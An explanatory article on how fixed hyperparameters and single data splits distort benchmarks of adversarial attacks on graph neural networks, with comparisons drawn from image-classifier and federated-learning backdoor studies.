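# Model selection and random data splits in adversarial robustness benchmarks

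## What does a benchmark of adversarial attacks compare?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a machine learning model's data that makes the model's predictions wrong. The change is usually small, such as a few altered pixels in an image or a few false links in a social network. Researchers have published many methods for finding such changes. A benchmark compares the methods by running each one against the same models, called victims, on the same datasets and counting the wrong predictions. If one attack causes wrong predictions on 40% of its targets and another on 30%, the benchmark ranks the first higher.

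Those percentages depend on the victim as well as the attack, and researchers must choose the victim's learning rate, its number of layers and the part of the data it learns from. Many benchmarks make these choices once, in advance, and then present the results as facts about the attacks. Other choices could give different percentages, and benchmarks of attacks on graph neural networks are especially prone to this problem.

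### A citation graph and one added edge

In a citation graph, each node is a research paper and each edge is a citation between two papers. A node's features record which words occur in the paper, and its class is the paper's topic. The topics of a few papers are known, and the task, node classification, is to predict the topics of the rest. Papers mostly cite work on their own topic, so the edges carry information that the words alone may lack.

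A graph neural network uses that information by mixing each node's features with those of its neighbours. The standard example is the graph convolutional network, or GCN, from Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. One layer of a GCN computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\tilde{D}^{-1/2}H^{(l)}W^{(l)}\right).$$

$H^{(l)}$ has one row of numbers per node and starts as the table of features. The matrix $\tilde{A}$ records the edges, plus an edge from every node to itself so that a paper's own words count. $\tilde{D}$ holds the number of edges at each node and rescales the sums. Training adjusts the weights $W^{(l)}$, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. With two layers, a paper's predicted topic depends on papers up to two citations away.

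Suppose, as a simplification, that each paper's words give it a score, positive for "neural networks" and negative for "theory", and that the network labels a paper by averaging its score with its neighbours' scores. Paper P scores +0.1 and its two neighbours score +0.5 and +0.3, so the average is +0.3 and the label is "neural networks". An attacker then adds one citation between P and a theory paper that scores −1.3. The average falls to −0.1 and the label changes to "theory", although P's text is unchanged.

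The same trick works poorly on a paper with many neighbours. If P had twenty neighbours and the 21 scores still averaged +0.3, the false citation would lower the average only to about +0.23.

### What the attacker may change and know

Much of the vocabulary for graph attacks goes back to Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, the first study of attacks on graphs whose nodes carry features. Write the clean graph as an edge table $A$ and a feature table $X$, and the altered graph as $A'$ and $X'$. The attacker has a budget $\Delta$, which caps the number of changes:

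$$\sum_{u}\sum_{i}|X_{ui}-X'_{ui}|+\sum_{u<v}|A_{uv}-A'_{uv}|\le\Delta.$$

With a budget of $\Delta=1$, the attacker may add or remove one edge, or switch one word on or off. In their main experiments, Zügner and colleagues set the budget to the target node's number of edges plus two, because well-connected nodes are harder to attack.

Attacks also differ in timing. In an evasion attack, the victim model trains on the clean graph and predicts on the altered one, while in a poisoning attack it trains on the altered graph. Poisoning is harder to plan because the attacker must anticipate how the changes will affect training. It is also arguably more natural for citation graphs, where the unlabelled papers are already part of the graph during training, so Zügner and colleagues treat it as the main case.

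Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) uses the three customary categories. A white-box attacker has the victim's parameters and the labels, and a black-box attacker has neither. A gray-box attacker has the training data and labels but cannot inspect the victim. It therefore trains a stand-in, called the surrogate, and looks for changes that fool it, relying on them to fool the victim too. The surrogate can be much simpler than the victim. Zügner and colleagues removed the nonlinear function from a two-layer GCN so that they could quickly compute exactly how any single edge change would move the surrogate's scores. Their algorithm repeatedly makes the most damaging permitted change until the budget runs out. A gray-box result thus involves two trained models, each with its own settings.

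The usual score is the misclassification rate, the share of attacked targets that the victim model gets wrong, so a higher rate means a stronger attack. Ngo and colleagues draw their targets only from nodes that the victim classifies correctly on the clean graph, so the attack causes every error under evasion. Under poisoning, the victim is retrained, and randomness in retraining may cause a few of the errors by flipping the predictions for borderline nodes.

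### Choosing a model and scoring it

Training sets a model's weights but not its hyperparameters, such as the number of layers, the learning rate and the dropout rate (the share of a network's units that training switches off at random at each step). A configuration is one complete set of hyperparameter values. The standard way to choose a configuration is to split the data into training, validation and test parts, train a model with each candidate configuration on the training part, and keep the model that performs best on the validation part. This is called model selection, or tuning. The test part is used only afterwards, to evaluate the chosen model. Risk assessment repeats this procedure over several splits and averages the test results.

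The test part has to be separate because the winning configuration's validation score overestimates its accuracy. Suppose 100 configurations all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the validation part has 500 nodes. Chance moves each measured accuracy up or down by about 1.8 percentage points. If those errors were independent, the best of the 100 would score about 84.5% on average, but only 80% on new data. Real configurations tend to make similar mistakes, which reduces the overestimate but doesn't eliminate it. *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation* compares the effect to testing many hypotheses and reporting the most striking one, and warns that it can be large when the sample is small and there are many configurations.

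When cross-validation is used to choose a configuration, the winner's score can be far too optimistic. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, simulated datasets of 40 samples with 6,000 features each, in which the two classes did not differ, so any classifier would perform at chance on fresh data. They tuned two kinds of classifier by cross-validation, which holds out each portion of the data in turn, and recorded the winning configuration's error. That error was below 30% on 38% of the datasets for support vector machines and on 18.5% for shrunken centroids, a simpler method. Repeating the whole tuning procedure inside each round of an outer cross-validation, without access to that round's held-out data, removed most of the bias.

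*A Fair Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* (Errica, Podda and colleagues, 2019) applied this separation to networks that classify whole graphs. For each of ten splits, they ran a fresh model selection on the training data, trained the winning configuration three times with different seeds, and averaged the test results. A seed fixes the randomness of one training run, such as the initial weights. The winning configuration can differ between splits, so the final average does not describe any single configuration. Errica and colleagues say it estimates the performance of a "class of models", in effect an architecture together with its tuning procedure.

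Tuning on every split takes a lot of computation, so some researchers tune once and reuse the result. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) examined a popular version of this shortcut, in which researchers tuned on the first five splits of a dataset and used the median value of each hyperparameter on every split, typically 100 of them. On one dataset, this lowered the reported error of kernel ridge regression from 16.7% to 15.7%, but lowered that of a Gaussian process classifier by only about 0.3 points. The shortcut favoured kernel ridge regression over the Gaussian process by a statistically significant margin on five of thirteen datasets. The comparison was therefore unfair even though both methods were tuned in the same way.

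### The quantity to estimate

These pieces are enough to write down what a benchmark of attacks should measure. For an attack $a$ with a given budget, it is

$$\mu(a)=\mathbb{E}_{S,\xi}\left[M\big(a;\,\hat{\lambda}(S),\,S,\,\xi\big)\right].$$

Here $S$ is a random split and $\xi$ is a random seed. $\hat{\lambda}(S)$ is the configuration that model selection picks using the training and validation parts of $S$. $M$ is the misclassification rate on targets from the test part, for a victim trained with that configuration, split and seed. So $\mu(a)$ is the expected misclassification rate when the victim's owner tunes the victim on whatever data is available. For a gray-box attack, $a$ includes the procedure for training and tuning the surrogate, which also depends on $S$.

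The formula adapts one from *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021), which defines the target of an ordinary benchmark as an average over splits and over every random choice in training and tuning. The original formula was meant for test error, which $M$ replaces here. The paper also distinguishes averaging over splits of one dataset from averaging over fresh datasets, which is impossible with a single dataset. For the same reason, a good estimate of $\mu(a)$ on one citation graph supports a claim about that graph but not about citation graphs in general, which would require more graphs.

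With $K$ splits and $R$ seeds per split, the natural estimate is

$$\hat{\mu}(a)=\frac{1}{KR}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{r=1}^{R}M\big(a;\,\hat{\lambda}(S_k),\,S_k,\,\xi_{k,r}\big).$$

Ngo and colleagues compute essentially this, with five splits and three seeds. A benchmark that uses a fixed configuration $\lambda_0$ on one split $S_1$ instead reports

$$M(a;\,\lambda_0,\,S_1,\,\xi_1).$$

The benchmark uses the constant $\lambda_0$ instead of the function $\hat{\lambda}$, and a single draw instead of the average. Running several seeds averages over $\xi$ but changes neither of these.

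The two substitutions cause different kinds of error. Using one split adds noise, because another split would give another number, and averaging over more splits reduces it. Fixing the configuration changes the quantity the benchmark estimates. Even averaged over a thousand splits, a fixed-configuration benchmark gives a precise value for the misclassification rate of victims with configuration $\lambda_0$, and any gap between that value and $\mu(a)$ remains. Bouthillier and colleagues derive the corresponding result for ordinary benchmarks. When every split reuses the configuration from a single round of tuning, the expected error of the estimate does not shrink to zero as the number of splits grows.

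The older literature on tuning is only a partial guide to the size and direction of the gap. The biases measured by Varma and Simon and by Cawley and Talbot are mostly optimistic, because tuning improves the same kind of score that the researcher then reports. In an attack benchmark, tuning maximises accuracy on clean validation data, while the reported number is the error rate on an attacked graph. A configuration with higher clean accuracy may have a lower or higher error rate under attack.

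### Why graphs are the main case

The formula isn't specific to graphs, but graph benchmarks are unusually prone to the problem, partly because labels are scarce. Kipf and Welling trained on 20 labelled papers per class, or 140 of the 2,708 papers in the Cora dataset and 60 of the 19,717 in PubMed. Training on a different split can produce a rather different network. The split also changes which configuration tuning selects and which nodes remain as targets.

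Researchers have also used very few datasets. In *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation*, Shchur, Mumme and colleagues (2018) pointed out that a number of new models had been tested only on the same splits of the same three citation graphs (Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed). When they tried another random split of the same sizes, the ranking of the models changed. Early research on attacks used similar datasets, and Ngo and colleagues note that most early attacks focused on graphs with fewer than 5,000 nodes.

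Fixed configurations are as old as the GCN. Kipf and Welling tuned theirs on Cora and reused the values on CiteSeer and PubMed. Even Shchur and colleagues, who averaged over 100 splits, chose one configuration per model by its average accuracy on Cora and CiteSeer and kept it for all eight of their datasets. In the notation above, they restored the average over $S$ but kept $\lambda$ constant. Ngo and colleagues tuned the victim separately on each of their five splits, so both the split and the configuration can vary in their results.

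## How have published attacks been tested?

Ngo and colleagues compared six published attacks with a simple baseline of their own. In an appendix, they recorded which victim models and data splits each attack's original paper used, and whether it tuned the victims. Most of those papers averaged over several runs or splits, but none clearly tuned the victim on each of several splits.

### How the six attacks choose their changes

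In this benchmark, every attack changes edges to flip the predicted class of one target node, and all six published attacks use a surrogate to find the changes. Nettack, the algorithm of Zügner and colleagues described above, scores each permitted change exactly on a linear surrogate. A permitted change must stay within the budget and roughly preserve the distribution of edges per node. A paper can gain only words that tend to occur alongside the words it already has. Zügner and colleagues tested the altered graphs on a GCN, on another graph network called Column Network, and on DeepWalk, which ignores node features and learns a list of numbers for each node from random walks along the edges.

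The Fast Gradient Attack, or FGA, uses a derivative instead of an exact score. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding*, trained a GCN as the surrogate and computed

$$g_{ij}=\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial A_{ij}}.$$

$L_t$ is the surrogate's loss on target node $t$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if nodes $i$ and $j$ share an edge and 0 otherwise. A positive derivative is a reason to add the edge, and a negative one is a reason to remove it. The attack changes the pair whose derivative has the largest absolute value, recomputes the derivatives, and repeats until the budget runs out. The first tests targeted a GCN and five methods that, like DeepWalk, turn each node into a list of numbers for a separate classifier.

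A derivative describes the effect of a tiny change in $A_{ij}$, but adding or removing an edge switches $A_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. When Zügner and colleagues plotted derivatives against the actual changes in their surrogate's loss, the two often disagreed, sometimes in sign. They gave this as a reason to prefer exact scoring.

Li, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph*, kept the derivative but used much less of the graph. Their attack, SGA, uses a linear GCN called SGC as its surrogate. A two-layer SGC ignores nodes more than two edges from the target, so the attack needs only that neighbourhood and a few candidate nodes to connect to it. The derivative almost vanishes when the surrogate's probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so Li and colleagues divide its scores by 5 before converting them to probabilities. On PubMed, SGA found its changes in 0.02 seconds on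 average, compared with 39.5 seconds for Nettack. They tested SGA on SGC, GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE and Cluster-GCN.

PGD (2019) and PR-BCD (2021) treat choosing which edges to change as a continuous optimisation problem. PGD, short for projected gradient descent, gives every possible edge change a weight between 0 and 1. It adjusts the weights together by gradient steps, brings them back within the budget, and uses them as probabilities to draw the changes. Storing a weight for every pair of nodes takes too much memory on a large graph, so PR-BCD works on a random block of pairs at a time. When Ngo and colleagues tried both on a citation graph of 169,343 papers, PGD ran out of memory and PR-BCD took about 21 seconds, including training its surrogate. Both attacks use a GCN surrogate. PGD was first tested on a single GCN, while PR-BCD was tested on a GCN and eight other models, several of them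 designed to resist attacks.

GOttack (2025) groups nodes by their position in small patterns of edges. It uses these groups to discard most candidate edges, then scores the rest on a GCN surrogate. It was first tested on GCN, GIN and GraphSAGE, and on four defended models.

### Splits and tuning in the original papers

The table combines the findings of Ngo and colleagues with what the original papers on Nettack, FGA and SGA report.

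| Attack | Surrogate | Runs or splits | Victim's configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | Linear GCN | Five "initializations/splits" | No tuning described |
| FGA | GCN | Random split, number unclear | Fixed for the embedding methods, unclear for GCN |
| PGD | GCN | Five splits | Unclear |
| SGA | SGC | Random split, number unclear | Tuned for each dataset |
| PR-BCD | GCN | Three splits | Fixed |
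| GOttack | GCN | One split | Fixed |

Ngo and colleagues describe earlier studies as typically limited by fixed hyperparameters, single splits or a narrow choice of targets. But in their own notes on the six papers, only GOttack clearly lacked multiple splits, and only GOttack and PR-BCD clearly used one configuration throughout.

GOttack's four authors also wrote the benchmark, with a fifth co-author, so its harshest finding is about their own work. That finding is probably also the most reliable, because they know how they ran those experiments. For the other five attacks they had to rely on papers and code, so "unclear" may mean only that a paper left out a detail.

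Nettack's entry is ambiguous because the phrase "initializations/splits" does not make clear whether the seed or the split changed between the five runs. Zügner and colleagues set aside part of the data for validation, but they describe using it to decide when to stop training the surrogate, not to choose hyperparameters.

The original papers also correct or complete the audit in several places:

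- Ngo and colleagues write that Zügner and colleagues evaluated Nettack on a GCN alone, although their own table of victims correctly includes Column Network and DeepWalk.
- They describe FGA's targets as random nodes from each class. Chen and colleagues also attacked the 40 nodes with the most edges and the 40 that lie on the most shortest paths between other nodes.
- They could not tell whether SGA's victims went through model selection. Li and colleagues write that they tuned the victims on the clean graph for each dataset.

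If Li and colleagues used one split per dataset, tuning SGA for each dataset was the same as tuning it for each split, and it fell short of the standard above only in using a single split. If they used the same configuration for several splits of a dataset, they took the shortcut that Cawley and Talbot criticised.

### Other conditions that differed

Even apart from splits and tuning, results from one paper are hard to compare with those from another. Three of the papers tested Nettack against a GCN on a graph they call Cora, under these conditions:

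| | Zügner and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the graph | 2,810 | 2,708 | 2,485 |
| Targets | 40 per run | 20 per class | 1,000 |
| Budget | Target's edges plus 2 | Up to 20 edges | Target's edges |
| Targets misclassified | 99% | 93% | 98% |

Budgets this large leave little room for a better attack to outperform a weaker one. Li and colleagues report that the GCN still classified 2.1% of the targets correctly after SGA and 2.4% after Nettack, a difference of three nodes out of 1,000. When the attacks could change the target's own edges, SGA did better than Nettack in eight of the ten comparisons on Cora and CiteSeer, but by 0.3 points or less in three of those eight. Another split could easily reverse leads that small. SGA's speed advantage is far too large for the choice of split to matter.

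The choice of targets can matter even more. Chen and colleagues tested FGA and Nettack against a GCN on a network of 1,490 political blogs, allowing each attack up to 20 changes. When targets were chosen at random and FGA could change only the target's own edges, FGA succeeded on 85.7% of targets and Nettack on 83.0%. On the 40 blogs with the most links, FGA succeeded on 45% and Nettack on 10%, so FGA's lead grew from under 3 percentage points to 35.

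Chen and colleagues concluded that FGA was stronger than Nettack in most cases. Ngo and colleagues found the opposite order for poisoning attacks on undefended models across three citation graphs, with an average rank of 1.65 for Nettack and 3.23 for FGA (1 is best). This reversal can't be attributed to tuning, because the budgets, targets and most of the victim models also changed. The PR-BCD paper doesn't help settle the order, because its experiments included neither attack, even on small graphs.

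### The Graph Robustness Benchmark

This inconsistency was already a common complaint in 2021. In *Graph Robustness Benchmark*, Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021) objected that papers used different datasets, splits and limits on the attacker, and they set out common rules. Their benchmark, GRB, has five graphs of between 2,680 and 659,574 nodes, seven ordinary models, twelve attacks and five defences. The data comes already split, with a scheme that sets several levels of difficulty for attackers and defenders. Zheng and colleagues also published leaderboards, the trained models and the altered graphs so that others could reproduce the results.

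GRB's attackers can see the graph and the training labels but not the victim model, which they may query a limited number of times. The model trains on trusted data that excludes the validation and test nodes, and attacks happen only after training. In one scenario, the attacker may add or remove edges, up to a set share of the graph's edges. In the other, the attacker adds a limited number of new nodes, each with a limited number of edges, without changing existing nodes.

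Zheng and colleagues chose evasion because a deployed model has usually finished training before anyone attacks it. They excluded test nodes from training because a defender who had seen the clean nodes could memorise them and pick out the additions. Zügner and colleagues had made the opposite choice for citation graphs. Both choices are reasonable, since GRB's setting resembles classifying new accounts on a social network and Nettack's resembles labelling the rest of a known archive.

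Ngo and colleagues say that GRB left out attacks on individual targets, poisoning, and the distinction between homophilic graphs, where linked nodes mostly share a class, and heterophilic graphs, where they mostly don't.

GRB standardises the split because Zheng and colleagues regarded random splitting as a source of bias when each paper used its own. This prevents any attack from being tested on an easier split than the others, but the ranking may still change on a different split, as Shchur and colleagues found for ordinary graph models. Ngo and colleagues instead test every attack on the same five random splits, which keeps the comparison fair and shows how much the results vary.

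Using published models involves a similar trade-off. If researchers test every attack on the same trained victim model, differences between attacks can't be due to the victim, but the ranking applies only to that victim. GRB includes a tool for automatic hyperparameter search, so researchers can also tune their own victims.

### Toolkits and ready-made splits

Many researchers build on existing code instead of rewriting each attack. For example, Ngo and colleagues reused parts of DeepRobust, a library of attacks and defences for images and graphs. Zheng and colleagues distinguish such a toolkit from a benchmark, because a toolkit supplies the methods without prescribing a common test. Two papers can therefore run identical attack code with different victim configurations and splits. A researcher who accepts a library's default configuration is testing against a fixed-configuration victim.

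Ready-made splits can be hard to avoid on large graphs. For the citation graph of 169,343 papers, Ngo and colleagues used only the ready-made split, because model selection on more splits would have taken too long. They report that SGA, with one edge change at test time, made a GCN misclassify 36.67% of targets (± 5.03 points). That spread comes from three training runs on the one split, while the spread for the smaller graphs covers fifteen runs, three on each of five splits. Readers need to know what was repeated to interpret the "±", because it includes variation between splits in one table but not in another.

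### Recent work

GOttack still used a single split and a fixed configuration in 2025, and the benchmark that criticised this practice appeared only in May 2026. Some recent research instead proves that no attack within a given budget can change a prediction. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this by dividing the graph's edges into groups, training a separate network on each group, and taking a majority vote. The same approach works for training labels.

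Each edge belongs to exactly one group, so adding or removing an edge can change at most one network's vote. Suppose 50 networks label a paper "neural networks" and 30 label it "theory". After nine altered edges, the worst possible result is 41 votes to 39, so the label stays the same. This holds for any nine edges, including those that no published attack would find.

More groups allow larger guarantees but leave less data for each network. On a version of Cora, Gosch and colleagues found that with more than 50 groups, almost no connections remained within each one, so they added edges predicted by a separate model and trained the networks on these fuller graphs.

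A guarantee of this kind removes the need to choose an attack. Its size comes from the lead in the vote, though, which still depends on the data split and hyperparameters used to train the networks. Averaging over splits is therefore as relevant to a certified defence as to a comparison of attacks.

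## Why can a fixed configuration change which attack looks stronger?

Suppose a benchmark runs two attacks against one architecture under two configurations, with these invented misclassification rates:

| | Configuration 1 | Configuration 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 40% | 25% |
| Attack B | 30% | 35% |

A benchmark that fixes configuration 1 ranks A first, and one that fixes configuration 2 ranks B first. If configuration 2 lowered both rates by the same 15 points, B would fall to 15% and A would keep its lead of 10 points. In the table, the change costs A 15 points and gains B 5. This is an interaction between attack and configuration, and its size is the change in A's lead:

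$$I=\big[M(A;\lambda_1)-M(B;\lambda_1)\big]-\big[M(A;\lambda_2)-M(B;\lambda_2)\big]=10-(-10)=20\text{ points}.$$

The ranking reverses only if the interaction is larger than the original lead. If the rates under configuration 2 were 30% for A and 25% for B, the interaction would be 5 points and A would still be ahead. Some of SGA's leads over Nettack are only 0.3 points, so a very small interaction could reverse them.

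Tuning on each split averages the two columns, weighted by how often each configuration is selected. If model selection picks configuration 1 on 60% of splits and configuration 2 on the rest, A averages 34% and B averages 32%. If it picks each on half the splits, they tie at 32.5%. A fixed configuration can therefore exaggerate an attack's lead even when the ranking is correct. How much this matters in practice depends on whether real attacks and hyperparameters interact.

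### How a setting can favour one attack

One reason is that the configuration affects the victim's margins. The margin of a prediction is the score for the correct class minus the highest score for any other class, and an attack succeeds when it pushes the margin below zero. For example, attack A might lower every target's margin by 1, while attack B lowers half of the margins by 3 and leaves the others unchanged. If every margin is 0.5, A succeeds on all targets and B on half. If a different weight decay (a penalty on large weights) raises every margin to 2, A succeeds on none and B still succeeds on half, so the ranking reverses even though every margin rose by the same amount.

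An attack that uses a surrogate also gains an advantage over one that doesn't when the victim responds to changes in the same way as the surrogate. Ngo and colleagues kept each attack's surrogate architecture the same for every victim, reasoning that attackers may not know which model they are attacking. Some victims will therefore resemble a given surrogate more than others do.

In graph networks, the number of layers also determines how far the effect of a changed edge spreads. In the earlier example of paper P, with one round of averaging, a false citation affects P only if P is one of the two papers it connects. With two rounds, a false citation at one of P's neighbours also affects P. An attack that can't change P's own edges therefore fails against the one-layer victim but may succeed against the two-layer one. SGA, by contrast, has difficulty if tuning picks a three-layer victim, because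 the prediction for the target then depends on nodes outside the two-edge neighbourhood that SGA's surrogate covers.

How a network combines the values of a node's neighbours (its aggregation function) matters for similar reasons. Averaging dilutes one false neighbour among twenty real ones, but a network that keeps only the largest value can respond to a single extreme neighbour however many others there are. Keeping only the largest value would therefore favour an attack that searches for extreme nodes. Ngo and colleagues tune the number of layers, among other hyperparameters, while aggregation varies across their victim architectures.

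### Initial weights and training time

Some of these effects appear in the mathematics of graph networks. Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, bounded how far an attack can move the output of a GCN with $T$ layers after $t$ epochs, or passes through the training data. Their bounds share the factor

$$P=\prod_{i=1}^{T}\left(2^{t}\,\|W_0^{(i)}\|+2^{t+1}\,\|W_*^{(i)}\|\right),$$

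where $W_0^{(i)}$ holds layer $i$'s initial weights and $W_*^{(i)}$ the weights that training is approaching. For an attack of size $\epsilon$, the bounds are

$$\gamma_{\text{features}}=\epsilon P\sum_u \hat{w}_u,\qquad \gamma_{\text{edges}}=\epsilon P\,\|X\|\,(1+TP).$$

The quantity $\hat{w}_u$ sums weighted walks of $T-1$ steps from node $u$, so it also depends on depth. Changed features enter the network only at the first layer, but a changed edge affects the mixing at every layer. As a result, doubling $P$ doubles the bound for feature attacks and roughly quadruples the bound for edge attacks when $TP$ is large. In theory, then, the same change in training settings affects the two kinds of attack unequally.

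The bounds are too loose to show how large the effect is. After $t=200$ epochs, $2^t$ exceeds $10^{60}$. Ennadir and colleagues note that $(1+\eta L)^t$ can replace $2^t$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $L$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. They approximate $(1+\eta L)^t$ as $1+t\eta L$, which is accurate only when $t\eta L$ is small. With $\eta L=0.01$ and 200 epochs, the exact expression is 7.3 and the approximation is 3. A model with a larger upper bound has a weaker guarantee but isn't necessarily more vulnerable.

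In their experiments, performance under attack differed by up to 50% between ways of initialising the weights, and a good choice did not sacrifice performance on clean data. Repeating a run with several seeds would miss this, because the seeds only draw different weights from the same distribution. The distribution is itself a setting, and so is the number of epochs. However, these differences are in the victim's robustness, which can increase greatly without changing how the attacks rank.

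### The learning rate and two attacks on images

Experiments on image classifiers have measured a reversal in which attack looks stronger. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) trained victim models with different learning rates and attacked each one in two ways. Both attacks may change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and neither attacker sees the victim's weights. The transfer attack designs images that fool ten surrogate models and then tries them on the victim. The query attack, SquareAttack, uses no surrogate. It alters random squares of the image and uses the victim's output scores to decide which alterations to keep, for up to 500 queries.

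The victims were ResNet-18 networks, a standard image architecture, trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. The other hyperparameters stayed at their defaults. Each attack used 1,000 test images, and the results average three runs. The table gives accuracy, so a lower number under attack means a stronger attack:

| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Under transfer attack | Under query attack | Stronger attack |
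|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% | Query |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% | Query |
| 0.002 | 91% | 15% | 20% | Transfer |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% | Transfer |
| 0.1 (default) | 95% | 0% | 26% | Transfer |
| 0.4 | 93% | 0% | 26% | Transfer |

The ranking of the attacks changes between 0.001 and 0.002. Across the full range, the query attack goes from 35 points ahead to 26 points behind, an interaction of 61 points.

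Zimmer and Karame explain the result by smoothness. Training with a low learning rate tends to produce a model whose loss curves sharply, so that its slope changes quickly between one image and a slightly different one. For the query attack, they use an existing lower bound on the size of change $\delta$ that an attacker needs:

$$\|\delta\|\;\ge\;\frac{c}{\|g\|}-2\sigma\frac{c^2}{\|g\|^3}.$$

Here $c$ is how much the loss must rise to change the prediction, $g$ is the slope of the loss at the image, and $\sigma$ is its greatest curvature. With $c=1$ and $\|g\|=2$, raising $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 1.5 cuts the guaranteed distance from 0.375 to 0.125. A smaller change to the image may therefore be enough to change the prediction when the loss is sharply curved, which fits the query attack's success at low learning rates.

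The transfer attack needs the surrogates' slopes to point in roughly the same direction as the victim's. Zimmer and Karame compared a surrogate trained at the default rate with victims trained at various rates. The median cosine similarity of the slopes was about 0.25 for victims trained at high rates and approached 0 for those trained at low rates. At a similarity of 0, the surrogate's slope gives no useful direction for attacking the victim.

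Their formal argument about transfer attacks is less convincing than the measurement. They state that an upper bound on the chance of transfer falls as the victim's curvature rises, but the curvature is subtracted in the denominator, so raising it alone makes the bound larger. The bound falls only when the slopes become less similar.

For this single network, the default learning rate of 0.1 is also about the best for clean accuracy, so a benchmark that kept the default would rank the attacks in the same order as one that tuned the learning rate. A benchmark fixed at 0.001 would reverse the order.

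The default was less lucky for another victim in the same study, an ensemble of seven networks. Each network trained on its own seventh of the data, and the ensemble averaged their outputs:

| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Under transfer attack | Under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (default) | 86% | 63% | 41% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 47% | 46% |
| 0.4 | 89% | 17% | 48% |

The query attack is stronger by 22 points at the default learning rate, but the transfer attack is stronger by 31 points at the learning rate that gives the best clean accuracy. The invented table shows the same situation, with a conventional default in one column and a tuned value in the other. The tuned value is the largest that Zimmer and Karame tried, so a higher rate might suit the ensemble even better.

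The configuration mattered less in other cases. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the query attack was ahead only at a learning rate of 0.001. Clean accuracy there was 47%, compared with 69% at a learning rate of 0.1, so nobody would choose that model as the target. On the single CIFAR-10 network, changing momentum (how much each training step carries over from earlier steps) from 0.8 to 0.95 made almost no difference to either attack.

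The 61-point interaction is probably larger than the interaction among graph attacks would be. A transfer attack and a query attack work in very different ways, whereas the six published graph attacks use similar surrogates and should respond more alike to a change in the victim. The learning rates also span a factor of 4,000. The surrogates kept their default settings throughout, and an attacker who trained them at a low learning rate, or who could make more than 500 queries, might move the point where the order changes.

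### Honest clients in federated learning

The attacks compared in federated learning have more in common. Federated learning trains a shared model on data that stays with many participants, called clients. In each round, a server sends the model to some clients, each client trains it on local data, and the server averages the changes they send back. A malicious client can plant a backdoor, which makes the model assign a chosen class to any input that contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. Backdoor accuracy is the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's class, so a higher value means a stronger attack.

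In federated learning, the victim is the shared model, and the honest clients' hyperparameters are a large part of its configuration. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (Lachnit and Karame, 2025) reviews 15 papers that proposed backdoor attacks. In those papers, honest clients nearly always trained for two epochs per round, while malicious clients trained for one to 15. The attacker's settings seem to have received more attention than the victim's.

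The A3FL attack came with a schedule that sharply lowered the honest clients' learning rate just as the attack began. When Lachnit and Karame held that rate constant at 0.02, backdoor accuracy after the attack fell by about 42%, although clean accuracy also fell by up to 9.7%.

The honest clients' learning rate affects how strong an attack looks. Suppose, as a simplification, that 10% of clients are malicious and that honest and malicious clients would make equal and opposite updates at the same learning rate. The malicious clients then outweigh the honest ones in a round only if their learning rate is more than nine times as high. Raising the honest clients' learning rate makes this harder and also helps them undo a backdoor in later rounds.

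Lachnit and Karame tested four attacks on a small image network trained on CIFAR-10, with 100 clients, ten of them malicious. They varied one honest setting at a time, along with the attacker's value for the same setting. The table shows how far the attacker's best backdoor accuracy fell, in percentage points:

| Change in honest clients' setting | A3FL | Chameleon | DarkFed | FCBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
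| Learning rate, 0.05 to 0.5 | 4.3 | 51.8 | 41.3 | 32.3 |
| Epochs per round, 2 to 20 | 13.0 | 62.2 | 35.5 | 27.3 |
| Batch size, 128 to 32 | 3.9 | 23.7 | 67.3 | Irregular |
| Momentum, 0.8 to 0.99 | 6.3 | 18.4 | 10.3 | 26.8 |
| Weight decay, 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 14.5 | 9.9 |

Every change in the table weakened the attacks, apart from FCBA's irregular response to batch size, where some combinations made the whole model collapse. But the size of the effect varied widely between attacks. The higher learning rate weakened Chameleon 12 times as much as A3FL, and changes to epochs, batch size and momentum each weakened a different attack most.

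Some of these changes had little effect on clean accuracy. For example, an honest learning rate of 0.2 gave about the same clean accuracy as 0.05 and much better resistance to backdoors. But the highest momentum reduced clean accuracy by up to 24.8 points.

Lachnit and Karame then recommended one configuration for honest clients and compared it with the settings in each attack's original paper. With a defence called FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose updates look suspiciously alike, backdoor accuracy during the attack was:

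| Attack | Original settings | Recommended settings |
|---|---|---|
| A3FL | 95.0% | 72.8% |
| Chameleon | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| FCBA | 39.4% | 23.5% |
| DarkFed | 12.2% | 12.7% |

Chameleon drops from a clear second place to about chance level (10%), and FCBA overtakes it. A3FL stays far ahead in both columns, as expected for an attack with such a large lead.

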